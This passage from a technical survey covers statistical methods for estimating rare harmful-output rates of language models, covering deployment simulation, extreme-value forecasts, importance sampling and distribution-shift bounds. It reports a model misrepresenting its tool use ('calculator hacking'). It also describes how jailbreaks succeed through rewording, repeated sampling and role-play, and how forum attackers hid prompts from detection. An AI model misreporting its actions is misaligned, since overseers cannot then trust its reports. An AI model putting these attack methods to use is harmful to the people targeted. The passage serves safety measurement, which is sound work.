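| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
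| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as though it had run a search. The true rate was 21 times the forecast. Assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about 3.

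The data did not support the first of the researchers' three preregistered hypotheses, that the simulation would forecast better than an assumption of no change. On a score based on how probable each forecast made the observed counts, the simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average ($p=0.66$). Two earlier versions of the forecasts also showed no advantage ($p=0.64$ and $p=0.20$). The simulation had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the other nine. A developer would want to use the simulation for the first group and last month's figures for the second, but nobody knows before release which group a behaviour will fall into.

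The second hypothesis was that the simulation would beat rate estimates derived from the difficult prompts. It did for 6 of 9 behaviours ($p=0.047$). Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation, because they had already seen the outcomes when they corrected an error in the competing estimates. They had also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, so some of its forecasts came after the model was out. They registered the new forecasts on 20 April 2026, the day before anyone on the team first looked at the outcomes.

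### Changed prompts and imperfect simulation

A forecast can fail because people write different prompts to the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions of the real product. The researchers separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. Write $r(P)$ for GPT-5.4's simulated rate on conversations from $P$, and $r^*$ for its real rate. Then

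$$\frac{r(P_{\text{old}})}{r^*}=\frac{r(P_{\text{old}})}{r(P_{\text{new}})}\times\frac{r(P_{\text{new}})}{r^*}$$

The first factor on the right is the error from changed prompts, and the second is the error from imperfect simulation. They can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

Imperfect simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated replies through different software from the live product, which they have since changed. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That figure is the best evidence for claims about typical prompts, because it directly measures how much failure rates change from one ordinary group of conversations to another.

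The result covers only the move from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. A single model's misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than rates did between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks. Recent conversations might therefore give better forecasts than a sample spread over months.

Software agents are harder to simulate because they run programs, edit files and send requests whose results depend on the outside world. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI staff, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. A judge model given a real and a simulated run side by side initially classified the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the simulating model the original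 run, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Old public conversations

Williams and colleagues tested a larger change in prompts using WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators gathered it in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 on OpenAI's recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

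*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study with five OpenAI models, used WildChat conversations to forecast failure rates, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tools and long tasks were about 37 times as large as those for the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short (about two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages), and 3% consist of a single greeting. Conversations two or three years old thus still predict how a new model behaves in ordinary chat, but they are a poor guide to its behaviour in uses that hardly existed at the time.

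### What a test without failures rules out

Even if the prompts do not change at all, a sample cannot measure failures that are too rare to appear in it. Suppose the true failure rate is $r$ and a tester draws $n$ conversations independently. The chance of seeing no failure is

$$(1-r)^n\approx e^{-rn}$$

The chance of finding no failures is 5% when $rn=\ln 20\approx 3$. A tester who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$. Sheahan and Carroll apply the same arithmetic to their 100,000 samples, where a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

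To support a claim of "fewer than one harmful answer in 100,000 conversations", a developer needs about 300,000 conversations without a failure. If one failure turns up, the requirement rises to about 474,000. The grader must also recognise every failure. If it misses half of them, a test of $n$ conversations with no detected failures shows only that the rate is below $6/n$.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including even one case. If it finds none, the upper bound on the failure rate is three in a million, which is 30 times the true rate. In its experiments, OpenAI did not expect to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

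Detecting unknown kinds of misbehaviour takes even more data, because an auditor may have to see several cases before noticing a pattern. The researchers' third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or higher. They assumed that their audit would detect any behaviour that occurred at least ten times in roughly 700,000 conversations. A behaviour at the threshold rate would occur 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. They chose 0.5% so that the total risk of a miss would stay at 5% even if there were ten new kinds. The audit found none, but the evidence that it would have detected one is weak. In a retrospective test it detected calculator hacking, but that behaviour was fairly common in GPT-5.1, where it first appeared.

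OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar caution about its alignment tests, stating that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A bound of a few failures in a million may be good enough for rude or careless answers, but it is a weak assurance about instructions for a nerve agent, where a single failure could do great harm.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

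Jones and colleagues extract more information from each test query by estimating its elicitation probability instead of recording whether one answer was harmful. The riskiest queries in a small sample then indicate how risky the worst query in a larger one will be. The method first converts each elicitation probability $p(x)$ into a score:

$$\psi(x)=-\log(-\log p(x))$$

The score rises with $p(x)$ and spreads out very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of queries above a high score $t$ falls exponentially:

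$$\log\Pr(\psi>t)\approx at+b,\qquad a<0$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score $q_n$ that only one query in $n$ exceeds, set the probability to $1/n$ and solve, then convert the score back into a probability:

$$q_n=\frac{\log n+b}{-a},\qquad Q_n=e^{-e^{-q_n}}$$

For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies $-\log Q_n$ by two thirds. The forecast is that one query in 10,000 will exceed about 0.002, and one in 100,000 will exceed about 0.017, or one success in about 60 attempts. This forecast would require testing only 1,000 queries, none with even a 1% chance of success.

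To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The Gumbel forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The Gumbel forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that rate and the 1.7 average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

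For safety, underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they falsely reassure developers. The bell curve's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, and the Gumbel method's were still too low 34% of the time. Since the Gumbel forecast depends on only ten queries, it can change considerably from one test sample to another.

In most of these experiments, "success" meant producing one particular sentence, because calculating its probability takes little compute. Some of the probabilities were extremely small, so a large error in orders of magnitude could be a tiny error in absolute terms. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled many answers to each query and checked for a key term. The average error there was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. They never tested a deployment more than a thousand times the size of the test,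 so a forecast for billions of queries assumes the line stays straight well beyond the data.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Estimating an elicitation probability near one in 10,000 by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of answers per query. Angell and colleagues reduce this cost with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, sample answers from that version, and correct for having made harmful answers more common. If $\pi$ is the original model and $q$ the unsafe version, then

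$$p(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot|x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{q(y|x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{c(x,y)>0\}\right]$$

Each harmful answer's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe model. If the unsafe model is 5,000 times as likely to write a harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the unsafe model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. It is precise only if the two models tend to be harmful in similar ways, since otherwise a few answers with huge weights dominate the total.

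On the harmful requests tested, the method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$. It needs access to the model's weights and depends on a judge model to recognise harm. Its results are statistical estimates, unlike the certified bounds that some verification methods compute for a fixed prompt.

Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times. The rewordings used no tricks and mostly kept the meaning, but the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A test set can therefore cover the right topics and still give the wrong rate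 if real users phrase their requests differently.

With estimates for many queries, the researchers could still forecast the worst case among new ones. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

An estimate of $F$ from 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests predicted the risk in the other 70% well. The split was random, so both parts came from the same distribution. Rewordings of the same request probably appeared in both parts, which would make prediction easier than for requests from new users.

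### Reaching rare failures in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) looks for rare failures among prompts instead of among the possible answers to one prompt. Its method, RareTrap, needs an exact prompt distribution to sample from, so it constructs one. It draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve, uses the vocabulary of a small auxiliary model to turn them into 40 word fragments, and sends the resulting text to the model under test. Because the fragments come from random points in that vocabulary, the prompts need not resemble anything a person would write.

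RareTrap then approaches the failure through a series of milder events, using a technique called sequential Monte Carlo. If $F_1,\dots,F_m$ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, and $F_m$ is the failure itself, then

$$\Pr(F_m)=\Pr(F_1)\prod_{j=2}^{m}\Pr(F_j\mid F_{j-1})$$

The algorithm expresses one very small probability as a product of several larger ones, which are easier to estimate. At each stage, it keeps the worst 10% of the prompts, makes small random changes to them to produce new prompts that are at least as bad, and uses the results to set a new threshold.

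The failures in these experiments were wasteful rather than dangerous. They were answers that ran to at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments) or repeated themselves endlessly. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the threshold for the worst 10% of each group of prompts rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. Of the last group, 33.5% reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of an answer that long is $0.1^3\times0.335=3.35\times10^{-4}$. The run used 3,700 prompts. Sampling that many directly would have produced about one such answer on average, too few for a useful estimate. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the probability was 1.3%, and in nearly every case that reached the limit, the model used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and wrote no visible answer.

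Changing the auxiliary model changes the prompt distribution, which shifted some estimates by up to a factor of 100. For example, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B gave overlong answers to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.93% of those built from the vocabulary of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer their figures as controlled measures for comparing models, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". RareTrap agreed with direct sampling in the four cases where they compared the two, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer failures.

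### Users who adapt

Each of these estimates holds for one distribution of prompts. Deployment Simulation relies on past conversations resembling future ones. The forecasts by Jones et al. and Angell et al. assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same source. RareTrap defines its own distribution, which removes the uncertainty about it but also means that the estimates do not carry over to any real group of users.

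The researchers acknowledge this limit. Jones and colleagues did not study any shift between test and deployment queries, and they warn that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model as well as repeat the same one many times. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of robustness when a new model can do something its predecessors could not, because people will then use it in new ways. OpenAI says the simulation complements but does not replace red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model.

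Searching for bad prompts is not enough by itself to forecast failure rates. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. Eshra and colleagues point out that a search shows where a model fails but does not give the probability of failure under an independently chosen distribution of prompts.

Jones and colleagues also suggest running their forecasts continuously on live traffic, so the estimates follow changes in how people use a model. A new jailbreak would affect the estimates only once its prompts, or others like them, appeared in that traffic.

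## How much of a guarantee survives when the prompts shift?

Once the prompts shift, a bound on the failure rate needs an ambiguity set, which is the set of prompt distributions the bound has to cover. The bound depends heavily on the distance measure used to define that set.

The calculations below start from a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. About 300,000 test conversations without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than this. All the bounds increase with the starting rate, so they hold with the same confidence.

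### From distance to failure rate

The failure rates under the old and new prompt distributions are averages of the elicitation probability $p(x)$:

$$p=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\,p(x)\,],\qquad q=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\,p(x)\,]$$

Many common distances are f-divergences. They apply a convex function $f$, with $f(1)=0$, to the ratio of new to old probability and average the result over $P$:

$$D_f(Q,P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[f\!\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right)\right]$$

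To find the highest $q$ in such a set, sort all outcomes into two bins, failures and everything else. Merging outcomes can never increase an f-divergence. If $Q$ lies within a distance $\rho$ of $P$, then

$$p\,f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)+(1-p)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right)\le\rho$$

and the largest $q$ that satisfies this inequality is the worst-case failure rate. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use the same reduction to two outcomes. Like the calculation here, their method leaves the model alone and asks how far its measured performance can be trusted.

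A model reaches the bound if it always fails on some prompts and never fails on the rest. If every prompt instead had the same 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, changing the prompts could not raise the failure rate. Language models fall between these two cases, so the true rate is often below the bound.

**Total variation** is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any single event. Failure is one such event, so a total variation distance of at most $\delta$ implies

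$$q\le p+\delta$$

With $\delta=0.01$, an adversary can raise the failure rate about a thousandfold, from 0.001% to 1.001%, by moving 1% of the probability from safe prompts to prompts that always fail. Kuhn and colleagues connect the set of distributions within total variation distance $\delta$ of the original to Huber's contaminated data. If a fraction $\delta$ of the prompts comes from an unknown source, the total variation distance is at most $\delta$.

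**A cap on the likelihood ratio** lets no prompt become more than $B$ times as common as before. Every failing prompt can then become $B$ times as common, and

$$q\le Bp$$

as long as $Bp$ is below 1. A cap of 1,000 gives 1%, which is also the CVaR of the failures at the worst 1/1,000 of cases.

**The chi-square divergence** uses $f(t)=(t-1)^2$. The two-bin inequality becomes $(q-p)^2/\big(p(1-p)\big)\le\rho$, which gives

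$$q\le p+\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}$$

until the right-hand side reaches 1. (Cauchois and colleagues define the divergence as half of this, so their formula has $2\rho$ under the root.) The quantity $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the standard deviation of a variable that equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Here it is about 0.32%, or 316 times the failure rate itself, which is why a moderate shift can do so much damage to a guarantee about rare events.

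**The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence** is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, taken over the new distribution and measured in nats. The worst-case rate is the solution above $p$ of

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}=\rho$$

A divergence of about 0.06 nats is enough to raise the failure rate from 0.001% to 1%. Making the failing prompts a thousand times as common adds $0.01\times\ln 1{,}000\approx 0.07$ nats to the divergence, and the slightly lower frequency of all other prompts subtracts about 0.01.

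*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves that for small sets built from smooth divergences, the worst-case cost grows in proportion to the cost's standard deviation. For KL, this suggests the approximation $p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)}$. But for such a rare failure, the approximation is accurate only at radii far below $p$. At 0.06 nats it gives 0.11%, about a ninth of the correct value.

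The table shows how large each set must be before a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 can rise to 1%, 50% or 100%.

| Distance | Worst-case rate | Radius for 1% | Radius for 50% | Radius for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $p+\delta$ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Likelihood-ratio cap | $Bp$ | 1,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Chi-square | $p+\sqrt{\rho p(1-p)}$ | 10 | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| KL, in nats | solve for $q$ | 0.06 | 5.1 | 11.5 |

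The choice of distance also determines how much a developer gains by making ordinary failures rarer. Suppose better training lowers the failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and the radius stays at the value in the 1% column. The ratio-cap bound falls by a factor of 10,000, to 0.0001%, and the chi-square bound falls to 0.01%. The KL bound falls only to about 0.4%. The total variation bound stays at 1% because nearly all the risk comes from the prompts that moved, which the improvement on ordinary prompts doesn't affect.

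### Distances between texts

These four distances compare probabilities one text at a time and don't account for similarity between texts. Adding a comma to every prompt may therefore shift the distribution as far as switching from cooking questions to chemistry questions.

The Wasserstein distance takes resemblance into account. It needs a distance between individual texts, and measures how far, on average, probability has to move to turn $P$ into $Q$. If the chance of failure $p(x)$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between prompts, then a Wasserstein distance of at most $r$ implies

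$$q\le p+Lr$$

Suppose the scale runs from 0 for identical texts to 1 for unrelated ones. With $r=0.01$ and $L=1$, the failure rate can rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100.

The difficulty is that $L$ can be large. One rewording that Angell and colleagues tested raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. If that rewording counts as a distance of 0.05, $L$ is at least 3.8 and the bound is at least 3.8%. The bound could be much higher. If every ordinary prompt is within a distance of 0.02 of one that always fails, an adversary can move half the traffic onto failing prompts without exceeding $r=0.01$.

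Opoku and Banahene (2026) face this problem with language-model prompts in *PromptShift-CRC*. They measure distance between sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and prove a bound that multiplies the average distance by a constant like $L$. They can compute the average distance but not the constant, so they describe the result as a statement about how the penalty grows and "not a computable certificate".

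### The population and the attackers

In the running example of one million prompts a day, 100 of them from attackers who succeed half the time, the expected number of unsafe answers per day is

$$999{,}900\times\frac{1}{100{,}000}+100\times\frac12\approx 10+50=60$$

The model keeps the developer's promise of fewer than 1 in 10,000, or 100 a day, although every second attack succeeds.

Both statements are true because they concern different distributions. The attackers contribute only 1 prompt in 10,000, so the distribution of all prompts, $Q$, hardly differs from the ordinary distribution $P$. The attackers' own distribution, $A$, may barely overlap with $P$. By the total variation bound, the 50% failure rate on $A$ alone implies that $A$ is at a distance of at least 0.49999 from $P$.

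To put numbers on both distances, suppose all 100 attacks use the same text, which ordinary users send once in a trillion prompts.

| Distance from $P$ | All prompts, $Q$ | Bound on failures under $Q$ | Attackers' prompts, $A$ | Bound on failures under $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.0001 | 0.011% | almost 1 | 100% |
| KL | 0.0017 nats | 0.057% | 27.6 nats | 100% |
| Chi-square | 10,000 | 32% | $10^{12}$ | 100% |
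| Highest likelihood ratio | $10^8$ | 100% | $10^{12}$ | 100% |

The true rates are 0.006% under $Q$ and 50% under $A$. For the whole population, total variation gives a useful bound, but the likelihood ratio doesn't, because one formerly rare prompt has become 100 million times as common. No distance gives a useful bound for the attackers.

Even the total variation bound does not guarantee the developer's promise, because it allows 110 unsafe answers a day, the number that would result if every attack worked. If attackers keep sending 100 prompts a day, the promise holds only while less than about 90% of them succeed. If the success rate stays at 50%, the promise fails once attackers send more than about 180 prompts a day. The developer therefore needs some evidence of how many attacks occur and how often they work, which the section on real attackers covers.

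The daily total is the right figure for harms that are individually small but add up, such as insults or careless advice. If an insulting answer to an attacker does no more damage than one to anyone else, then 60 such answers a day are six times as bad as 10, and a limit on the average describes the damage fairly well.

When a single failure could outweigh all the others, as with nerve-agent instructions, a developer needs to know how often people who seek such an answer get one, because they are the ones likely to use it. That rate is 50% here, regardless of how many cooking questions other people ask.

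An average can reflect this difference if it weights failures by severity. Suppose an ordinary failure has a weight of 1 and a successful attack a weight of 10,000. The day's weighted total rises from about 10 to about 500,000, and successful attacks account for nearly all of it. The average would still depend on the number of attacks, which the developer would have to predict.

### Prompts missing from the reference distribution

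So far, we have assumed that ordinary users send the attackers' text at least occasionally. If they never send it, its likelihood ratio is infinite. Kuhn and colleagues show that the KL and chi-square divergences are then infinite too, so no KL or chi-square set of finite radius contains a distribution that includes the new text. A guarantee over such a set can therefore be valid without covering any new jailbreak.

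*Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) says that a scenario "pops" if it has zero probability in the reference distribution but a positive probability in the worst case. Total variation allows popping, while KL can only suppress or reweight existing scenarios. But allowing new prompts adds little to the guarantee, because the bound $p+\delta$ counts every one of them as a failure and so is the same for a model that refuses them all and a model that answers them all.

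The problem goes well beyond exotic attacks, because a tester has only a finite sample of prompts rather than their true distribution. A KL set centred on that sample contains only reweighted versions of it. In *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025), for example, the adversary reweights a fixed collection of evaluation tasks while a search looks for instructions that perform well on them.

If a sample of 300,000 prompts contains no failure, no reweighting of it can produce one. The estimated worst-case failure rate is therefore zero at every radius, which is plainly wrong as a claim about the world. Replacing the observed zero with the upper confidence limit of 1 in 100,000 corrects only for ordinary prompts that the sample missed by chance.

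A Wasserstein set can include new prompts if they are close enough to old ones. In a numerical test, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) found the worst cases of a Wasserstein set more realistic than those of a set based on one f-divergence. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a set with a radius of zero contains only the reference distribution, while a set with a radius as large as the greatest distance between two scenarios contains every distribution concentrated on a single scenario. For prompts, a radius that large turns the constraint into a per-prompt constraint over every possible text.

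### Trying again

The bounds so far concern single answers, but an attacker can repeat a prompt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in $N$ attempts is

$$1-\big(1-p(x)\big)^N$$

An elicitation probability of 0.1% becomes about 10% over 100 tries, 50% over 693 and 63% over 1,000. In the running example, where the jailbreak works half the time, an attacker who tries five times has a 97% chance of success. These figures apply only if nobody notices the repeated attempts and blocks the account.

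In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repeated sampling by sending 50 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. With one answer per request, a judge model found no successes. With 100 answers per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the share at about 42%. A cruder method, which counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave 100%, partly because some of the answers were incoherent. More answers also give a judge more chances to make a mistake, so a high success rate over many tries is credible only if the judge is reliable.

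Requests also differ in how easily they succeed, so a tester cannot simply put the average success rate into the formula. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters $a$ and $b$. The share of requests that succeed at least once in $N$ tries is then approximately

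$$1-\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With $a=0.4$ and $b=4$, values that they use in a simulation, an average attempt succeeds 9% of the time. If all requests were alike, 99% of them would succeed within 50 tries. Under the Beta distribution only about 66% do, because a few easy requests account for much of the average and the hard ones hold out for longer.

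Estimating each request separately causes the opposite error. A request with no success in 100 tries gets an estimated success probability of zero, so its forecast stays at zero for any number of tries. Feng and colleagues tested three attack methods against GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, using 159 harmful requests. After 1,000 tries per request, between 72% and 100% of the requests had succeeded at least once. Forecasts made from 100 tries were off by an average of 12 percentage points with separate estimates and 1.7 with the Beta distribution. As the researchers point out, the fitted parameters describe one collection of requests under one attack method. A shift in the requests can therefore invalidate the forecast.

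### Calibrated guarantees under harmless shifts

A change in the prompts can break a guarantee even without an attacker. Conformal methods, which calibrate a system on labelled examples, show this clearly because their error limits are set in advance. In a typical application, the model gives each answer a confidence score and abstains when the score is too low. The developer uses a calibration set to choose a threshold that keeps errors among the given answers within the limit. The guarantee needs almost no assumptions about the model, but it does need the calibration examples and later cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A change in the prompts breaks this condition.

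In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested such thresholds on multiple-choice science questions, with an error budget of 10%. They chose a threshold for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using a standard prompt template, then changed the template but kept the threshold.

| Template | Errors, old threshold | Questions answered | Errors, new threshold | Questions answered |
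|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.3% | 86.9% | 7.3% | 86.9% |
| Formal wording | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |

With the template that asked for reasoning, the error rate was twice the allowed rate. Recalibrating the threshold on examples with that template restored the guarantee, but the model then answered barely a third of the questions.

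The formal template did almost no harm, even though both new templates are as far from the standard one as possible when measured prompt by prompt, since no old prompt contains the new wording. The guarantee depends on how much the shift changes confidence scores and errors, which can be far less than the change in the prompts. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives two bounds on the error rate after a shift. The first is the budget plus the largest increase, at any threshold, in the rate of confident wrong answers. That increase is at most the total variation distance between the old and new problems, and substituting this distance gives the second bound, the familiar $p+\delta$. The reasoning and formal templates show how loose the second bound can be. Both bounds hold on average over possible calibration sets, so the error rate with an unlucky set can still exceed them.

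Salem and colleagues also changed only the mix of questions. They calibrated the threshold on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half the test questions hard, so no group became more than 1.5 times as common. The average error rate for Qwen3-4B rose from 7.0% to 9.9%, which was still within the budget, but the error rate exceeded the budget in 47% of trials, compared with 11% before the shift. For Llama-3.1-8B, violations rose from 9% to 32% of trials.

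Part of this may be an artefact, since the researchers defined difficulty by the same confidence score that the threshold uses. When they took the ratings from a different model, the violation rates were 31% and 36%. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced the rates to 2% or less for both models, but only because the tester knew in advance which groups might grow and had labelled examples from each.

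Such thresholds can guarantee a low error rate only for groups with many calibration examples. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which applies conformal thresholds to the tool calls of language models, calculates that five examples can certify an error budget no smaller than 16.7%, or one in six. By the same arithmetic, a budget of 1 in 100,000 needs at least 99,999 examples from the group, and a developer is unlikely to have that many from users of a new jailbreak. The paper found that violations under a fixed threshold increased with the total variation distance between the old and new mix of calls. It recommends estimating this distance and recalibrating before the shift is large enough for violations to exceed the budget.

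The problem extends beyond language models. Cauchois and colleagues report that error rates rose by 50–100% when other researchers rebuilt two standard image-recognition tests by following the original procedures. In their own experiments on nine ordinary datasets, they calibrated prediction ranges to contain the right answer 95% of the time, but the ranges often fell short of 95% after even slight reweighting of the test data.

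A system can also adjust its threshold continuously. In the method Opoku and Banahene study, the system sets a limit for each answer's risk score, learns the actual score afterwards, and becomes more cautious after each violation and slightly less cautious after each success. With a violation budget of 10% and a step size of 0.01, the violation rate over 10,000 prompts will be within about 0.9 percentage points of 10%, even if an adversary chooses the prompts.

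The guarantee applies to the average over time, and it depends on learning of each violation after it happens. Giving more weight to past prompts that resembled the current one did not consistently improve results in the experiments. With the same budget and step size, about 900 prompts without a violation can relax the limit enough to allow more than 100 violations in a row.

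## How far do real attackers move the prompts?

To use a bound for shifted prompts, a developer has to know how far attackers' prompts lie from ordinary ones. The answer depends on whether the distance compares the prompts' wording, their meaning, or how often people send them. The same attack can be close to ordinary prompts on one of these scales and far from them on another.

### Ways to measure the distance

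A language model assigns every text a probability. Perplexity converts this into an average per word fragment. For a text of $n$ fragments,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next fragment of text as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports perplexities for successful attacks, computed with the small open model Vicuna-7B. The averages ranged from about 2,300 to 4,300 for GCG, an algorithm that searches for strings that make a model comply, and from 8 to 14 for attacks in readable language.

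Sentence embeddings compare meaning instead. Two versions of a request should have similar embeddings even if they share few words.

It is also possible to compare whole collections of prompts. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, trained a small model on each of several chat collections and measured how well it predicted the prompts in the others. A developer could do the same with ordinary traffic and a collection of attacks. The result would be closely related to the KL divergence, since for attackers' prompts $A$ and ordinary prompts $P$

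$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A,P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}[-\ln P(x)]-H(A)$$

The first term is the average surprisal of the attackers' prompts under a model trained on ordinary traffic. The second term is the entropy of $A$, which measures how much the attackers vary their prompts.

An attacker's prompts can look ordinary and still come from a distribution far from the ordinary one, because no ordinary population sends one text over and over. An attacker who does so has an entropy of zero. If the text has 100 fragments and a perplexity of 9, the formula gives a divergence of $100\ln 9\approx 220$ nats. For gibberish with a perplexity of 4,000, the divergence is about 830 nats. The KL bound for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 reaches 100% at only 11.5 nats, so it is useless to the developer in both cases.

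The last measure is the attackers' share of all traffic, which caps the total variation distance whatever they write.

### Jailbreaks from forums

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in open datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 (9.3%) were jailbreaks. This percentage doesn't measure how common jailbreaks were among all the prompts people sent to chatbots, because the collection includes only prompts people chose to share.

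The jailbreaks averaged 555 word fragments, 1.5 times the length of the other prompts. In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, most of them lay close to harmless prompts that asked the chatbot to play a character in a game or story, which is unsurprising because jailbreaks often use role-play. This closeness makes jailbreaks hard to identify by meaning alone, although reducing 384 dimensions to two can distort distances.

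Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts, 79% shared jailbreaks only once, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. To avoid detection, some Discord users asked others not to spread a prompt to public platforms, and one family of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. A collection of public jailbreaks therefore lags behind what the more careful attackers use.

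### Attacks in public chat logs

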